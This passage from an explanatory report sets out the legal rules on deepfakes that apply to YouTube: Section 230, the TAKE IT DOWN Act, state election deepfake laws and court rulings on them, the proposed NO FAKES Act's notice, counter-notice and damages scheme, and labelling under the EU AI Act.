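A candidate can limit the privacy risk by leaving the optional checkbox unticked when enrolling, turning off the tool after the election, and deleting the ID details from their payments profile. Turning off the tool is less practical for a journalist, because the risk of impersonation continues after the election and YouTube would stop searching for their likeness.

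## What does the law require of YouTube?

YouTube offers likeness detection by choice. No US federal law requires it to search for deepfakes of politicians and journalists, to show those people what it finds, or to grant most of their removal requests. YouTube wrote the privacy rules that its reviewers apply, including the exceptions for satire, and it could change those rules or withdraw the tool. The law does require it to remove sexual deepfakes quickly, and biometric privacy laws limit how it may scan faces. Copyright law also gives it a strong reason to act on copyright notices.

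YouTube can set its own procedure for likeness complaints largely because of Section 230, a 1996 provision of US communications law that blocks most lawsuits against a website over what its users post. A candidate can sue the maker of a defamatory deepfake, but usually not YouTube for hosting it. Section 230 does not block claims under federal intellectual property law, such as copyright, so YouTube handles copyright complaints under a procedure set by Congress.

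Four sets of rules deal with deepfakes directly: the TAKE IT DOWN Act, state election laws, the proposed NO FAKES Act and the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | What it covers | What YouTube must do about a user's video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | In force | People who publish the images, and platforms | Intimate images, real or AI-made | Remove it within 48 hours of a valid request |
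| State election laws | In force in about 31 states | Mainly the makers and sponsors of political ads | Deepfakes in election campaigns | Usually nothing |
| NO FAKES Act | Bill awaiting a Senate vote | People who publish replicas, platforms, and makers of some AI tools | Realistic AI replicas of anyone's face or voice | Remove it as soon as feasible after a notice, and block later copies |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Labelling duty applies since 2 August 2026 | Makers and professional users of AI generators | Deepfakes in general | Nothing directly |

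### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime in certain circumstances to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery", according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The act also requires platforms to remove these images on request.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. The week before, its chairman had sent reminders to 15 companies, including YouTube's parent company, Alphabet (FTC, 2026). Within 48 hours of a valid request, a platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, so the victim does not have to report each one. In guidance for businesses, the FTC warns of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation and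 advises platforms to give every request a tracking number and explain any refusal.

The act protects politicians and journalists like anyone else, but only against sexual deepfakes. If a candidate reported a sexual deepfake of herself at 9 a.m. on Sunday 1 November 2026, YouTube would have to remove it by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the day of the midterms. If the deepfake showed her taking a bribe instead, federal law would not require YouTube to remove it.

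The act probably changes less at YouTube than at many other sites, because YouTube already prohibits pornography. The act also does not require platforms to search for faces. They can find identical copies by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from each file, without knowing who is in the picture.

### State laws on election deepfakes

About 31 states regulate political deepfakes, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, cited by Walker (2026) in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*. At least 28 of those states require disclosure of AI-generated content.

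*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (Wiley Rein, 2026) describes three types of state law. Most states with such laws require a visible or audible label. Some, including Texas and Maryland, prohibit realistic AI impersonations made to deceive voters. Others, such as Montana and Virginia, give people a right over their own face and voice, so a candidate can sue much as a copyright owner would. Some states in this last group exempt political campaigns, which removes much of the law's value to a candidate.

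These laws mostly bind whoever made or paid for the ad. In most of the states, a candidate can sue the sponsor to get the ad taken down, but in a few, such as Maryland, only the state can enforce the law. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

A lawsuit against a sponsor works only if the candidate can find the sponsor. Ken Paxton's campaign has an address and lawyers, but the operator of an anonymous channel may have neither and may live abroad. A removal request to YouTube is likely to be the candidate's only practical remedy against such an uploader, even in a state with a strict law.

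### What the courts have decided

Federal courts have struck down election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii. According to Wiley Rein, the courts found that both laws violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech because they did not exempt satire.

In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, ruled against two California laws that Christopher Kohls, the maker of an AI parody of Kamala Harris, had challenged. One required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230. The other restricted the distribution of deceptive election deepfakes and allowed parody only with a label, which he found violated the First Amendment.

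The ruling on platforms matters more to YouTube because states cannot change Section 230, a federal law, whereas they could rewrite a law on campaign ads to exempt satire. If other courts agree with Mendez, only Congress can require YouTube to remove political deepfakes.

Kohls and a state legislator asked a federal court to suspend Minnesota's law, but in January 2025 the judge refused for procedural reasons. Kohls labelled his videos as parody, so the law was unlikely to affect him, and the legislator had waited too long to sue. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

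### Candidates' complaints in 2026

Candidates used these laws, or threatened to use them, against their opponents. In August, Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted a video on X in which an AI-generated Rebecca Cooke, his Democratic opponent, says she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Walker reports that Cooke's lawyers sent Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter on 30 September. He replied with an AI-generated video of a duck yelling "cease and desist".

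Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint in September against the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick. His campaign's AI-made ads showed her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Patrick's spokesperson dismissed the video as "obvious parody", but the campaign took the ads down.

Goodwin's complaint depends partly on when the period covered by Texas law began. The law prohibits such ads within 30 days of an election if the sponsor intends to influence the result. Counting back from election day, 3 November, the period began on 4 October. Goodwin argued for counting back from the start of early voting, 19 October, which would move the beginning to 19 September. Her reading makes sense given how many people vote early, but a court may hesitate to stretch a criminal law beyond its ordinary wording.

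Jessica Bichler, a Democratic candidate for the North Carolina senate, sent her opponent, Michael Lee, a cease-and-desist letter in August over his AI-generated ads. North Carolina has no law against using AI in campaign ads, so she would have needed other grounds, such as defamation, to take him to court.

All three candidates complained about the person behind the video, and none of the complaints Walker describes had produced a ruling by early October. Patrick's ads did come down, which suggests that a complaint can work without a ruling when the sponsor has a reputation to protect, though Van Orden's duck suggests that this won't always happen.

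### How far the NO FAKES Act has got

The NO FAKES Act would require YouTube to remove nonsexual deepfakes. Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, lead the bill in the Senate. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists 16 sponsors, eight from each party. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight, and sent an amended version to the full Senate on 24 June.

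On 30 September, Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but can be blocked by any senator. Ted Cruz, a Republican who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz questioned whether the bill could affect satire from sites like The Onion, or the AI-made images President Trump shares. Cruz offered to work with Blackburn on changes.

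The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Even if it became law on 31 December 2026, it would not take effect until 180 days later, on 29 June 2027.

### The right the bill would create

The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) gives every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their face or voice. A digital replica is a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. Either the person did not actually perform or appear in the recording, or someone materially altered the fundamental character of what they did. This definition covers a wholly synthetic speech and probably real footage with a redrawn mouth. It would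 not cover a cartoon or a clip that leaves out half of a sentence.

The right is a form of property. A living person can license it but not sell it outright, and a licence needs a signature, a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and a term of no more than 10 years. After death the right passes to the heirs for 10 years, which they can extend in five-year steps up to 70 years if they keep using the likeness publicly.

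Many of these terms suit singers and actors, who might license a replica. The bill would give politicians the same right, though they are more likely to use it to stop one.

Under the bill, anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised replica could be liable, as could a company that sells a tool mainly designed or marketed to imitate specific people without permission. Google would probably not be liable for offering a general video generator such as Veo, because the bill protects the makers of tools that can produce replicas but have a different main purpose.

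### What YouTube would have to do after a notice

Under the bill, YouTube would become liable for a user's video only after it received a valid notice or a court order, or deliberately avoided receiving one. The sender of a notice would have to identify the person and the video, and state in good faith that the use is unauthorised and that none of the bill's exceptions applies. A press secretary could send the notice for a candidate, but would have to declare under penalty of perjury that they were authorised to.

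YouTube would then have to remove the video "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and tell both sides. The bill sets no deadline in hours. Because YouTube can block a video in seconds, "feasible" might mean almost immediately, but YouTube could argue that it needs time to check the notice.

YouTube would also have to remove, without another notice, any copy that matches the reported video's digital fingerprint and is uploaded after YouTube has processed the first notice. Suppose a forger uploads ten identical copies of a deepfake on Monday, the candidate reports one on Tuesday, and YouTube processes her notice on Wednesday. YouTube must remove that copy and any identical one uploaded on Thursday, but she has to report the other nine separately because they were already up.

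Likeness detection could help her find those nine, if she had enrolled before Monday. It could also find altered versions, which the bill's duty may not cover. A platform may choose its own fingerprinting method, and with the simplest kind, trimming one second from the file changes the fingerprint completely. A method like the one in Content ID would recognise many edited copies. Neither method would link six fake videos that show the same person saying different things.

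Beyond requiring YouTube to block these copies, the bill expressly imposes no duty to monitor. If the bill became law, YouTube could stop searching for faces and still comply.

### How an uploader could fight back

Open-internet groups criticised earlier versions of the bill for giving uploaders no formal way to contest a removal, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The 2026 version lets uploaders file a counter-notification, which they must sign on paper before a notary. In it, they must explain why the video is lawful, supply contact details, and accept that the complainant can sue them in a US federal court.

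YouTube could then choose to restore the video, but only after 14 days and only if the complainant had not sued. If this had been the law in 2026, a satirist whose counter-notification arrived on 21 October could not have had the video restored before 4 November, the day after the midterms. A platform that restored it sooner would risk losing its protection from liability.

The process also removes anonymity. YouTube would have to send the complainant a copy of the counter-notification, including the satirist's address. Even without a counter-notification, a complainant could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering YouTube to identify the uploader. The clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order, and no judge has to decide first whether the video is satire. A state employee who mocks the governor under a pseudonym would have good reason to worry about being identified.

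Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a material fact in a notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. Uploaders who lie in a counter-notification face the same penalty.

### What a violation would cost

A person who wins a lawsuit would receive either a fixed sum or their actual losses plus the violator's profits, whichever is greater.

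| Who violates the right by publishing a replica | Fixed sum |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online platform | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that has tried in good faith to follow the notice rules | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that has not tried in good faith | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

If each view counts as a display, a platform that ignored the notice rules would reach the $750,000 maximum for a deepfake after 150 views, at $5,000 per view. For 100 deepfakes, it could owe $75 million, compared with $2.5 million for a platform that had made a good-faith effort. A platform that removes the videos as the bill requires would owe nothing.

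### The exceptions

The bill exempts replicas in genuine news or public affairs coverage if they are relevant to the story, so a broadcaster could show part of a deepfake to debunk it. It exempts documentary and biographical uses unless they create a false impression that the recording is authentic. It also exempts fleeting or negligible use, and use in "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody" if that use is consistent with the public interest. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

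A publisher cannot escape liability by disclosing that AI made the video or that the person did not authorise it. This is stricter than YouTube's current rules, under which reviewers consider disclosure as one factor. The Republican Senate committee therefore could not rely on the words "AI GENERATED" in its video of James Talarico. It would have to argue that the video was commentary or satire, which would be harder because the committee invented remarks for him.

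The bill also leaves state laws on election-related replicas in place. A campaign that published a deepfake could face claims under both the federal law and its state's election law.

### The case for the bill

Members of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, have called on Congress in an open letter to pass the bill (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). Performers earn their living from their faces and voices, and an unauthorised replica could compete with them for work. A federal right would also protect them in states that have no such law.

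On the Senate floor, Blackburn extended the argument to everyone, presenting the bill as a tool against online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Her argument is persuasive for a video of a fake doctor selling pills, which nobody would defend as satire, but it does not address Cruz's objection about political videos.

YouTube endorsed an earlier version of the bill in April 2025, arguing that a platform cannot tell by itself which replicas a person has authorised, so the people depicted should notify it. This is a good argument about consent, since a candidate knows better than YouTube whether she agreed to appear in an ad. But she is a poor judge of whether her opponent's ad about her is fair satire.

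### The case against it

Critics mainly fear that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid paying damages. At the committee vote, the Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed the 2025 version, argued that it would push platforms to use filters that cannot recognise lawful uses, and would let complainants unmask anonymous speakers too easily. The counter-notification addresses some of the criticism of earlier drafts, but the 2026 version still includes the subpoena.

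The bill's incentives support the critics. Suppose YouTube is 90% sure that a video is lawful satire. If the politician is certain to sue, leaving the video up would cost YouTube an average of $2,500 (10% of $25,000), plus legal fees. If YouTube earned $5 per thousand views, the video would need 500,000 views to earn back the $2,500. Removing it would cost YouTube almost nothing, because the bill doesn't penalize platforms for taking down lawful speech.

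Under one provision, a platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a video is not a digital replica owes only actual damages. Read literally, this limits YouTube's liability if it mistakes a deepfake for real footage, but not if it recognises a deepfake and wrongly decides that it is satire, which is the harder judgement in many campaign videos.

Congress could deal with much of this through a narrower bill that extends the protection for reasonable mistakes to all the exceptions and requires a judge to approve any subpoena that would identify the maker of a political video. Neither change would weaken a singer's claim against a cloned song.

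### Whether YouTube would gain from the law

S&P Global (2026) describes a coalition behind the bill that includes Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms. The bill would make YouTube liable, but YouTube has already built much of what it would require, which may help explain the company's support. YouTube runs a system for complaints about faces, and Content ID has matched copies of videos for years. A smaller rival would have to build or buy similar systems.

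That advantage is probably modest. The bill requires a platform to block only copies that match a fingerprint, and simple fingerprinting software is cheap. A small platform would spend more on staff who can judge thousands of notices. The bill would not require rivals to copy the expensive part of YouTube's system, the search for faces.

Two other provisions help Google more directly. One protects makers of general AI generators such as Veo. Under the other, a platform's voluntary use of a tool to remove content does not by itself count as knowledge of a violation, so YouTube could keep using its detection systems with less fear that a plaintiff would cite them in court.

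YouTube would also lose Section 230 protection against these claims, because the bill classes the new right as intellectual property. Likeness detection could then increase YouTube's legal exposure, because it shows people deepfakes they might never have found, and each one could lead to a notice with at least $25,000 at stake. YouTube's support for the bill is therefore weak evidence that it plans to burden its rivals, though the law would cost YouTube less than it would cost most of them.

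### Labels in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required people and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The disclosure must be clear and reach viewers no later than when they first see the content. For obviously satirical or creative works, a discreet notice that does not spoil the work is enough. Violators can be fined up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

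The duty to label deepfakes covers professional use, so it applies to a political party or an advertising agency but not to someone who makes a deepfake as a hobby. A separate rule requires companies that build AI generators, including Google with Veo, to mark their output in a form that software can read. YouTube does not take on either duty by hosting a video that somebody else made.

Other EU laws can still require YouTube to act. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that receives a clear notice of illegal content risks liability if it leaves the content up. Other European and national laws determine what is illegal. One of them, the GDPR, lets people demand the erasure of personal data that a company uses unlawfully, with an exception for freedom of expression. The United States has no comparable federal right, so a French presenter may have a legal claim to get a deepfake removed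 when an American presenter can rely only on YouTube's own rules.

A label does not necessarily defeat such a claim. Italy's data protection authority found that the fakes of the journalist Enrico Mentana did harm despite being labelled, and the experiments with warned viewers support that finding. A forger in Europe could therefore comply with the AI Act's labelling duty and still have to take the video down.
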